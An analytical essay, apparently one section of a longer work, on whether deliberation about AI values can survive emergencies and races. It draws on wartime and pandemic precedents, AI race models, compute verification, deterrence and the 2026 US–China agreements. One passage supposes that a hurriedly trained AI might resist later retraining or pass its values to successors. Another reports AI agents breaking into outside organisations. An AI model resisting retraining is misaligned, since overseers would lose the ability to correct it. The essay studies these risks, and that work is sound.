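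The pandemic was the closest thing to an experiment, because almost every country faced the same virus at about the same time. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that political incentives largely explained these decisions, and that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. Serbia's constitution required parliament to confirm the emergency, but the government banned gatherings of more than 100 people and then argued that parliament could not meet.

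Democracies did worse in the pandemic than their earlier record suggested. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that a stronger rule of law went with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour. One possible reason is that democracies have more rules to break. The shared threat reduces the selection problem but does not remove it, because each government still chose whether to declare an emergency. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a country with good courts will follow its own emergency rules.

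### The Manhattan Project

The closest precedent for debating values during a weapons race is the American project that built the atomic bomb. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory at his own request.

Rotblat later asked why others with the same motive had stayed. The most common reason, he recalled in *Rotblat Account*, was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb worked, which they wanted to settle before debating its use. Some wanted to wait until Japan's defeat because the bomb might save American lives, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons for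 leaving, so his colleagues could not weigh them.

Rotblat may not have left the Manhattan Project purely for reasons of conscience. The historian Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues the project partly pushed him out. A dispute over French scientists had given the head of the British team a reason to remove members who were not British, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. The work continued without him, and CERN Courier notes that few people at the laboratory questioned whether it should.

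A more organised attempt came from Chicago on 11 June 1945. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on nuclear weapons. They therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

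For readers who thought such an agreement impossible, they also argued that the arms race would begin in earnest with the first explosion, so the United States should delay that explosion and build up its lead. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. Supporters of slow deliberation can use this example to show that restraint can sometimes make sense even to people who care only about winning the race.

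Officials did consider a demonstration of the bomb. A panel of four leading scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Compton wrote in *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee* that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel also said it had no special competence in the political questions. On 21 June the Interim Committee, which had asked for the panel's advice, confirmed its earlier recommendation to use the bomb.

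On 17 July 1945, the day after the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). They asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and to weigh his moral responsibilities even then. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not forward the petition until August. An assistant then filed it as secret, and according to the Nuclear Museum it never reached Truman or the secretary of war.

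The United States bombed Hiroshima 56 days after the Franck Report and three weeks after the test, so the scientists who had put off the debate until they knew the bomb worked had almost no time for it. The war with Japan also made debate harder by giving the project a new purpose after its original one had disappeared. Secrecy kept the public out, and the dissenters could reach the president only through officials who wanted to use the weapon.

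A wider debate might have reached the same decision. Franck and his colleagues doubted that Americans would support the first use of such an indiscriminate weapon, but 85% of respondents approved of the bombing in a Gallup poll that August. The respondents answered after the bombing, as the war was ending, so their approval is weak evidence of what they would have chosen in June.

Within a week of Hiroshima, the government published an official account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Its *General Summary* said that in a free country the people should debate the questions the bomb raised and decide them through their representatives. This happened to some extent in 1946, when Congress gave control of atomic energy to a civilian commission after many scientists had campaigned against a bill that favoured the military. Deliberation had resumed, but it could only govern a weapon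 that already existed. Sixty years after Hiroshima, Vaynman (2005), of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that the questions of how to control nuclear materials and restrain the arms race were still unresolved.

### Decisions that war hastened

War has also helped settle questions about values that people had argued over for generations. Americans had disputed slavery since before independence. Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation of 1863 and the Thirteenth Amendment of 1865 abolished it within five years of the start of the Civil War.

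The Second World War put a plan for social insurance on Britain's political agenda, but voters had a say before it became law. In June 1941 the government asked the economist William Beveridge to chair a committee on the subject. His report of December 1942 proposed a system to protect everyone from poverty due to unemployment, sickness or old age. It took about 18 months, as long as Ireland spent deliberating over abortion. The public bought hundreds of thousands of copies. Churchill's government would not commit to the main laws before an election. Labour won that election in 1945 and began passing them the next year.

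Roosevelt and Churchill agreed on the Atlantic Charter in only a few days, at a meeting in August 1941. It set out eight principles for the postwar world, including the right of all peoples to choose their own form of government. Churchill told Parliament a month later that this right referred mainly to countries under Nazi rule, not to the British Empire. Opponents of colonialism read it literally, and in 1943 the African National Congress published a document that applied the charter to Africa. The hurry did little harm because the charter was general and people could go on arguing about its meaning.

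These cases refute the claim that war always stops moral progress. They are weaker evidence that war improves people's judgement, since the same urgency produced the internment order in ten weeks. Abolitionists and social reformers had also done most of their thinking in peacetime, and war gave them the chance to act on it. That chance is less useful to people who have not yet reached conclusions.

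Many wartime powers did lapse, though some took years. Britain stopped detaining people without trial under its wartime regulations in 1945, but kept identity cards until 1952 and food rationing until 1954. Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* describes the economist Robert Higgs's "ratchet" theory, in which a government's powers grow in a crisis and never fully return to their earlier level. The Defense Production Act supports his theory, since Congress passed it for the Korean War and the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in 2026. Britain's elections are a counterexample, because they fully resumed after the war.

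### Whether AI values could be restored

Britain could hold an election in 1945 because the voters, parties and electoral laws were still there, and because soldiers and officials accepted the result. Emergency rule had also depended on the cooperation of many people, most of whom wanted their ordinary lives back. A government that used AI systems as its police, clerks and soldiers would need far less human cooperation. It would be more like Sulla, whose army obeyed him, than like an early Roman dictator who relied on his fellow citizens.

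An AI's values might also outlast the emergency. If a government hurriedly trained a dominant AI to put military victory above everything else, the AI might resist later attempts to retrain it, or pass the same values to its successors. There might be no equivalent of the 1945 election, even if everyone agreed the danger was over.

Companies still replace their commercial AI models within months. The harm an emergency does therefore depends heavily on when it comes. A war that interrupted deliberation for five years might do no lasting harm if people could still replace their AI systems throughout, whereas a five-week crisis could do much more if it came while somebody was building a system with a decisive lead.

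Emergencies also add to the yearly risk that deliberation ends for good, which matters most for a long process. If, for illustration, an emergency came every 20 years and each had a 5% chance of ending deliberation for good, a 1,000-year process would have only about an 8% chance of surviving them all. To raise that to 95%, people would have to cut the risk from each emergency to 0.1%.

### What distinguished the powers that ended

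*Permanent Emergency*, an essay on constitutional design, observes that constitutions regulate how emergencies begin in far more detail than how they must end. The modern cases differ in how long emergency powers could last, who approved them and whether they led to permanent changes. In India, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ruled under an emergency from 1975 to 1977, then called an election and lost.

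| Emergency | Time limit | Who approved it | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, from 1861 | None at first | The president, then Congress in 1863 | A ruling that limited military trials |
| Britain's postponed elections, 1940–45 | One year at a time | Both houses of Parliament | None to elections |
| Exclusion of Japanese Americans, 1942–44 | None | The president, with support from Congress | A precedent that stood until 2018 |
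| India, 1975–77 | None once parliament had approved it | The government, then parliament | Constitutional changes, many of them soon reversed |
| Turkey, 2016–18 | Three months, renewable | The government, then parliament | A more powerful presidency |

Three features made it easier for emergency powers to end:

- *A fixed term.* V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, counts it as a violation of democratic standards when a government expands executive power without an expiry date and oversight. But an expiry date is little use if the leader controls the renewal. Hitler's Enabling Act of 1933 had a four-year term, and a parliament of his own supporters renewed it twice. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that each renewal should need a larger majority, rising to 80%, so that a minority of just over a fifth could eventually end the emergency.
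- *A separate body to declare the emergency.* A Roman dictator did not appoint himself, and Britain's House of Lords could veto any extension of Parliament's life. This makes it harder to invent a crisis, but governments may look for a way around it. In the pandemic, many used executive decrees as a substitute. Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency.
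- *Limits on permanent change.* CIDOB (2024), citing the Council of Europe, recommends that countries approve permanent changes only after normal democratic politics has returned. Britain largely followed this rule with the Beveridge plan. Turkey changed its constitution during its emergency, and the new presidential powers remained when the emergency ended. In India in 2018–2019, the Israel Democracy Institute notes, emergency measures and a later constitutional change effectively ended the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir.

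People running a slow process could adopt all of these rules before a crisis came. For example, they could let a government restrict or redirect an AI system for three months if a body that would not control the system approved. Each extension would require a larger majority. They could also forbid anyone to change the values of a dominant AI during the emergency, and give several independent organisations a copy of the earlier system. The copy would be useful only if those organisations had the computing power to run it and the authority to put it back in charge.

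## Whether the process can obtain the coordination it needs

A country can adopt emergency rules for its own AI systems, but it can't make a rival adopt them. Premise 4 of the objection is that a slow process needs coordination it doesn't supply. Some critics of the long reflection go further and argue that people would have to make the choices they had meant to reflect on before they could get the coordination needed to start reflecting.

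### The circularity charge

Felix Stocker makes this argument in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. He thinks that ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, and that a 10,000-year reflection might need much more. Some 500 generations would have to make sacrifices for distant descendants, and he suspects they would do so only if they lived long enough to see the result. They might also need enhanced minds to reach a conclusion. But whether to extend lives or alter minds on this scale is the sort of question they were meant to consider during the reflection.

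The charge is stronger the harder these early choices are to undo. Governments can withdraw from a treaty that cuts nuclear arsenals, but a world government with the only army might never give up power. Stocker accepts that reversibility is the issue, and doubts that people could reverse human enhancement or certain political reforms. His argument is therefore strong against a plan that needs a permanent world authority, but weak against one that needs a treaty with an expiry date. It is also weaker against short processes, because most people taking part in a ten-year deliberation would live to see it end without any new medicine.

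Stocker thinks the best reply to his own argument is that the reflection could be very fast. If a planet-sized computer could finish the work in days, rivals would have little time to break away. But as with one-step extrapolation, people would first have to build it, and they could make disastrous choices in the meantime.

He also argues that a long reflection would unravel. If people expect somebody to break it, waiting is worth less to them, so more of them want to break it too, until nobody waits. This can happen, but it isn't inevitable. Suppose 20 parties would each get 100 from a completed reflection, 60 from breaking away early, and nothing if they waited while somebody else broke away. Each should wait if it thinks the chance that all 19 others will wait is above 60%. If each of the others independently has a 98% chance of waiting, the chance that they all will is 68%. If each has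 a 97% chance, it is 56%, and everyone should break away. With many parties, a small loss of confidence can therefore end a stable reflection.

Hanson objects to how much control the reflection would require. Many small choices that push in the same direction can add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and he thinks it would deserve to be called "world government". People would grow used to a static world and come to see it as right. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could block it, and the reflection might go on forever.

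As with the worry about stagnation, supporters can answer that they want to block only a few exceptional steps. This removes much of Hanson's objection, although those steps include some that companies and armies badly want to take. A fixed term would deal with the veto, because the arrangement would lapse unless people renewed it. But everyone would know when the race could restart and would prepare for it.

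In *Against Longtermism* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that caution can last, because selection favors less cautious groups. A group that lets others make the sacrifices can use a technology with, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of destroying humanity, and flourish for a long time before the disaster happens. If the cautious majority tries to suppress such groups, it may need to fight wars or deceive them, which brings other dangers.

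Selection of this kind takes time. Like the rival described earlier that reinvests everything, a reckless group that started with 1% of the world's resources and grew at 5% a year against everyone else's 4% would take about 480 years to reach half. By then there would be a 38% chance that it had already killed everybody. A deliberation could survive such a group for decades but not for millennia. Schwitzgebel was arguing against plans that rely on a future of a million years. After one reader pointed out that nobody knows enough to rule out a stable form of government that keeps the risk low, he conceded to readers that his argument was perhaps not decisive on its own.

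The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that coordination does not require a single authority over everyone. Countries have barely pursued cloning or genetically modifying people, even though doing so could have made them more competitive and they had no explicit agreement against it. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also criticises treating restraint as worthless unless it is permanent and universal.

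These cases show that societies sometimes give up valuable technologies for decades. They are less reassuring about AI, because no country expected cloning to give a rival a decisive lead. Nuclear weapons had an obvious military use, and nine countries now have them despite a treaty against their spread.

### What race models show

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when rivals don't coordinate. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that gives everyone a payoff of 0.

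A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − *e* if another team's does, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

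s = μ/(en)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. More rivals or more enmity therefore mean less safety, while a larger *μ*, which makes skill matter more than risk-taking, means more. The table applies the paper's formulas to the case where *μ* is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
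| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Teams that know something about capabilities take more risks than teams that know nothing, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to skimp on safety. In this example, however, public information is safer than private information when enmity is moderate. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability.

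The model assumes a single race in which the winner takes everything and nobody can make an agreement, so its percentages are not forecasts. Later work changes some of these assumptions. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* compares the same three information conditions and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a country gets a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely. A country that races has an 85% chance of avoiding disaster.

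With those payoffs, suppose two equal countries could both pause, and that racing while the other paused would raise a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Pausing is then better for it as long as *W* is below 0.45, meaning that it would lose less than about half of what winning is worth if a careful rival won. A country that expects to lose everything in that case should race. *W* matters for the same reason as enmity does in the earlier model, and governments can influence it by how they promise to treat the loser.

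Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking companies that can change their speed of development at any time and watch each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading company's AI is ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that ends their profits. They race if the risk is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can occur, depending on what each company expects of the other. Restraint is easier when the companies are more patient or safety research is faster.

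Suppose two companies are evenly matched, racing would make both companies' profits grow by 10% a year, and safety research advances half as fast as AI can. On Fudenberg and Koh's formula, they do better by keeping to the safe pace only if racing carries a risk of disaster above 5% a year. At 2% a year, they would both make more money by racing, although the chance of disaster within a decade would be 18%. The companies in the model count only their lost profits, so one that cared about other people's lives would slow down at a lower risk. Governments may be no more careful. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

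Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest systems for a while before releasing them, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is compatible with the earlier finding that ignorance is safer, which concerns racers who have no agreement and use information to decide how much risk to take. Parties to an agreement use information to catch cheats. Inspectors therefore need to report whether each side is keeping to the agreed limits, but need not publish how good each side's AI is.

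### A game of reflection and haste

A simple game shows how quickly they must report it. Two powers, A and B, each choose whether to reflect or hurry. The first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B reflects | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A reflects | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A hurries | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two powers play only once, each does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so both hurry and get 1, when they could each have had 4 by reflecting. Playing repeatedly can change this. Suppose each power reflects until the other hurries, then hurries forever after. Let *w* be the weight a power puts on the next round compared with this one. Reflecting is worth 4/(1 − *w*) in total. Hurrying brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Reflecting is at least as good if *w* is 0.25 or more, so even quite impatient powers could cooperate.

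This depends on there being later rounds in which to punish a cheat. If hurrying once wins a decisive lead, the winner can keep taking 5 while the other side gets nothing, and no amount of patience makes reflection the better choice. Between these extremes, suppose hurrying wins a decisive lead with probability *p* before the other side can respond. If such a lead is worth *V* in each later round, cooperation holds when

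w(4 − p(V − 1)) ≥ 1

With *w* at 0.9 and *V* at 5, the powers can tolerate a *p* of up to 72%. If world domination is worth 20 a round, they can tolerate only 15%. If they also believe that half of all hasty winners would destroy everyone, including themselves, *V* falls to 10 and the limit rises to 32%. Persuading rivals that haste is dangerous therefore makes an agreement easier to keep, even if it doesn't make them less hostile to each other.

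In practice, *p* depends on whether others can detect and stop a cheat before it gains a decisive lead. Nobody knows how large that lead has to be, but suppose it required AI that could complete tasks eight times as long as the rival's AI could. If task length doubled every four months, a cheat would need a year to gain that lead, assuming the other side made no progress. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, it would need three months. An agreement that takes a committee a year to enforce could work in the first case but would be useless in the second.

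If one side cheats, it may not be enough for the other to resume its own research, since the cheat would still be ahead. The other side might have to cut off the cheat's supply of chips or shut down the cheat's data centres.

### Verification and deterrence

Parties can agree on rules without agreeing on values. Two governments might disagree about religion, democracy and the purpose of AI and still agree to limit the size of training runs. They can also make their promises conditional. If the 20 parties in the earlier example signed a treaty that took effect only once all of them had joined, none would be bound to wait while others were still free to hurry. Each party would still need proof afterwards that the others were complying. Knowing the limits of what another party will accept helps during bargaining, but it isn't enough to establish what is happening inside that party's data centres.

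Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to watch, because advanced chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally record a trace of the model they are training and that developers keep a log of each training run. Inspectors would check that the traces on a sample of chips matched the logs, and would track chip sales so that no large stock went missing.

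Random checks can detect violations even when they cover only a small share of chips. If a country had a million registered chips and used 1,000 of them for a forbidden project, inspecting 3,000 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed limits of this kind in a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, 16 such chips would take about five years to reach the training limit, while a data centre with 100,000 of them would take about seven hours. Inspectors could therefore ignore very small clusters but would have to watch large ones continuously.

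The weak point is progress in software. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two thirds each year, then after five years 16 chips could do work that takes nearly 3,900 today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research itself, as the draft treaty does. Ideas are much harder to inspect than chips, so an agreement that lasted for decades would need increasingly intrusive controls, and Hanson's objection would apply again.

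Deterrence needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting it gain a decisive lead, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project has also outlined how such threats might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. In the game, sabotage punishes a cheat before it gains the decisive lead, so it can work even when there would be no later rounds in which to punish cheating.

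Deterrence is safe only if each side knows when the other is close to a decisive lead, and better software leaves few signs that a satellite could see. A government might misread those signs and attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent. Deterrence could also stop one-step extrapolation, because a government building a superintelligent AI to compute what humanity wants would look, from outside, the same as one building it to rule the world.

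*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence can give countries more time to solve the technical and social problems of AI, while cooperation improves the chance of solving them in each year of that time. Each therefore makes the other more valuable. The paper adds that limited verification, if both sides have agreed to it, is unlikely to increase the risk of military escalation. This seems right, since a government that can send inspectors has less need to guess what the other side is doing.

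### Spending a lead

A country or company that is clearly ahead could slow down by itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the company behind always races, while the leader moves a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. As with Anthropic's promise to delay, the pause can't outlast the lead unless the rival also agrees to slow down.

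A lead of 18 months might be enough for a citizens' assembly on one question, but not for a ten-year deliberation. Using the lead to deliberate also uses up the leader's safety margin, and if the leader has underestimated its rival's progress, it may already have lost the lead.

The American government currently wants to keep its lead in AI. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese AI models, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He also thought China was probably many years behind in making its own AI chips. If so, the United States could wait longer before China caught up than most estimates of the gap between AI models suggest, but its government would have to be willing to wait.

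### Removing the motive to fight

A shared plan for the outcome could make the race less bitter. Yudkowsky proposed CEV partly to avoid giving people a motive to fight over an AI's starting procedure. In 2004 he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were careful enough to build a safe AI and afraid of ruining the future by their own mistakes. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. He would never agree to obey the Qur'an, so they could only suggest something they would accept themselves, such as having the AI work out what he would want if he knew more, and including the whole world in the calculation. Both sides could accept this because each hopes the extrapolation will prove it right.

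The race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows why this could help. If every team planned to run the same procedure for everyone, a team would find a rival's success nearly as good as its own, and enmity would fall towards zero. The teams wouldn't have to trust each other completely, because they can take full precautions even when some enmity remains. Where *μ* is 1 and no team knows its own or any other team's capability, two teams take full precautions once enmity is 0.5 or lower, and five teams do so once it is 0.2 or lower.

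But rivals would need some way to check each other's plans. A team can announce that its AI will serve all humanity and then write code that serves its own government. Rivals may also disagree about whose wishes count, how far to extrapolate them, and what happens to minorities. They have reason to fight over these choices, which could determine the outcome.

Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. He set aside teams that wanted to take over the world and teams too careless to fear their own errors, and asked whether the rest would have anything left to fight about. He wrote that he didn't know, though he thought they could agree not to care. But the teams he set aside are the ones that make a race dangerous, so CEV is more likely to prevent a conflict between two cautious teams than to stop a reckless one.

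Ongoing human reflection could offer rivals the same reassurance if their citizens were guaranteed a part in it. Outsiders could check this process more easily than a computation, because they could watch an assembly at work, but a hostile participant would have years to obstruct it.

### Calls and agreements in 2026

Several attempts at coordination came in 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations. In July, an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The request suggests that the signatories did not think the means of slowing down, such as ways to verify an agreement, existed yet.

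In September Amodei proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. His essay set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, then coordination across the industry, then coordination between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

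Evaluators could do more for coordination than they have so far. They might see a company's most advanced systems before release, which would give the company less time to hide a lead. They would need to be able to tell rivals what they found, or at least whether the company was keeping its promises. But an American evaluator working inside an American company would not reassure China.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditing might reveal dangerous work sooner, but the reported terms don't limit how fast a company may develop AI.

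Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed a few days earlier to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested later talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

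The planned US-China channel for AI incidents will be hard to build. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the limit of what relations between the two countries allowed. He thought China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up, which complicates any deal.

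Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the state news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The published accounts mention no inspections. Neither side could easily tell whether the other was complying, since even a person who approves an AI's recommendation in two seconds would count as involved.

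Neither government showed much intention of slowing down that same week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Three days later Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

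| Measure | Would it slow AI development? | Time it could give for deliberating about values |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Not by itself, since it asks for tools | None yet |
| Amodei's proposal | Yes, if companies and countries take the later steps | Whatever time safety research needs |
| White House accord | No | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | None directly |
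| Draft treaty on training runs | Yes, if the main powers joined | As long as the treaty lasted |

None of these measures sets aside time to decide what AI should ultimately serve. They are meant to keep AI from escaping control, helping terrorists or starting a war by accident. This matters most for proposals to control the pace of development, because if that pace depends on safety research, development will speed up again once researchers solve the safety problem. A company could then release a controllable AI that serves whatever its owners want.

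People could use a slowdown adopted for safety reasons to deliberate about AI's values. If AI companies kept to half their maximum speed, ten years' worth of progress would take twenty, and a public deliberation could run during the extra decade. Its organisers could do this without having to persuade the US or Chinese government that moral reflection is worth waiting for, which neither has shown any sign of believing. They would only need to start early enough to reach at least a provisional answer before the reason for the slowdown disappeared.
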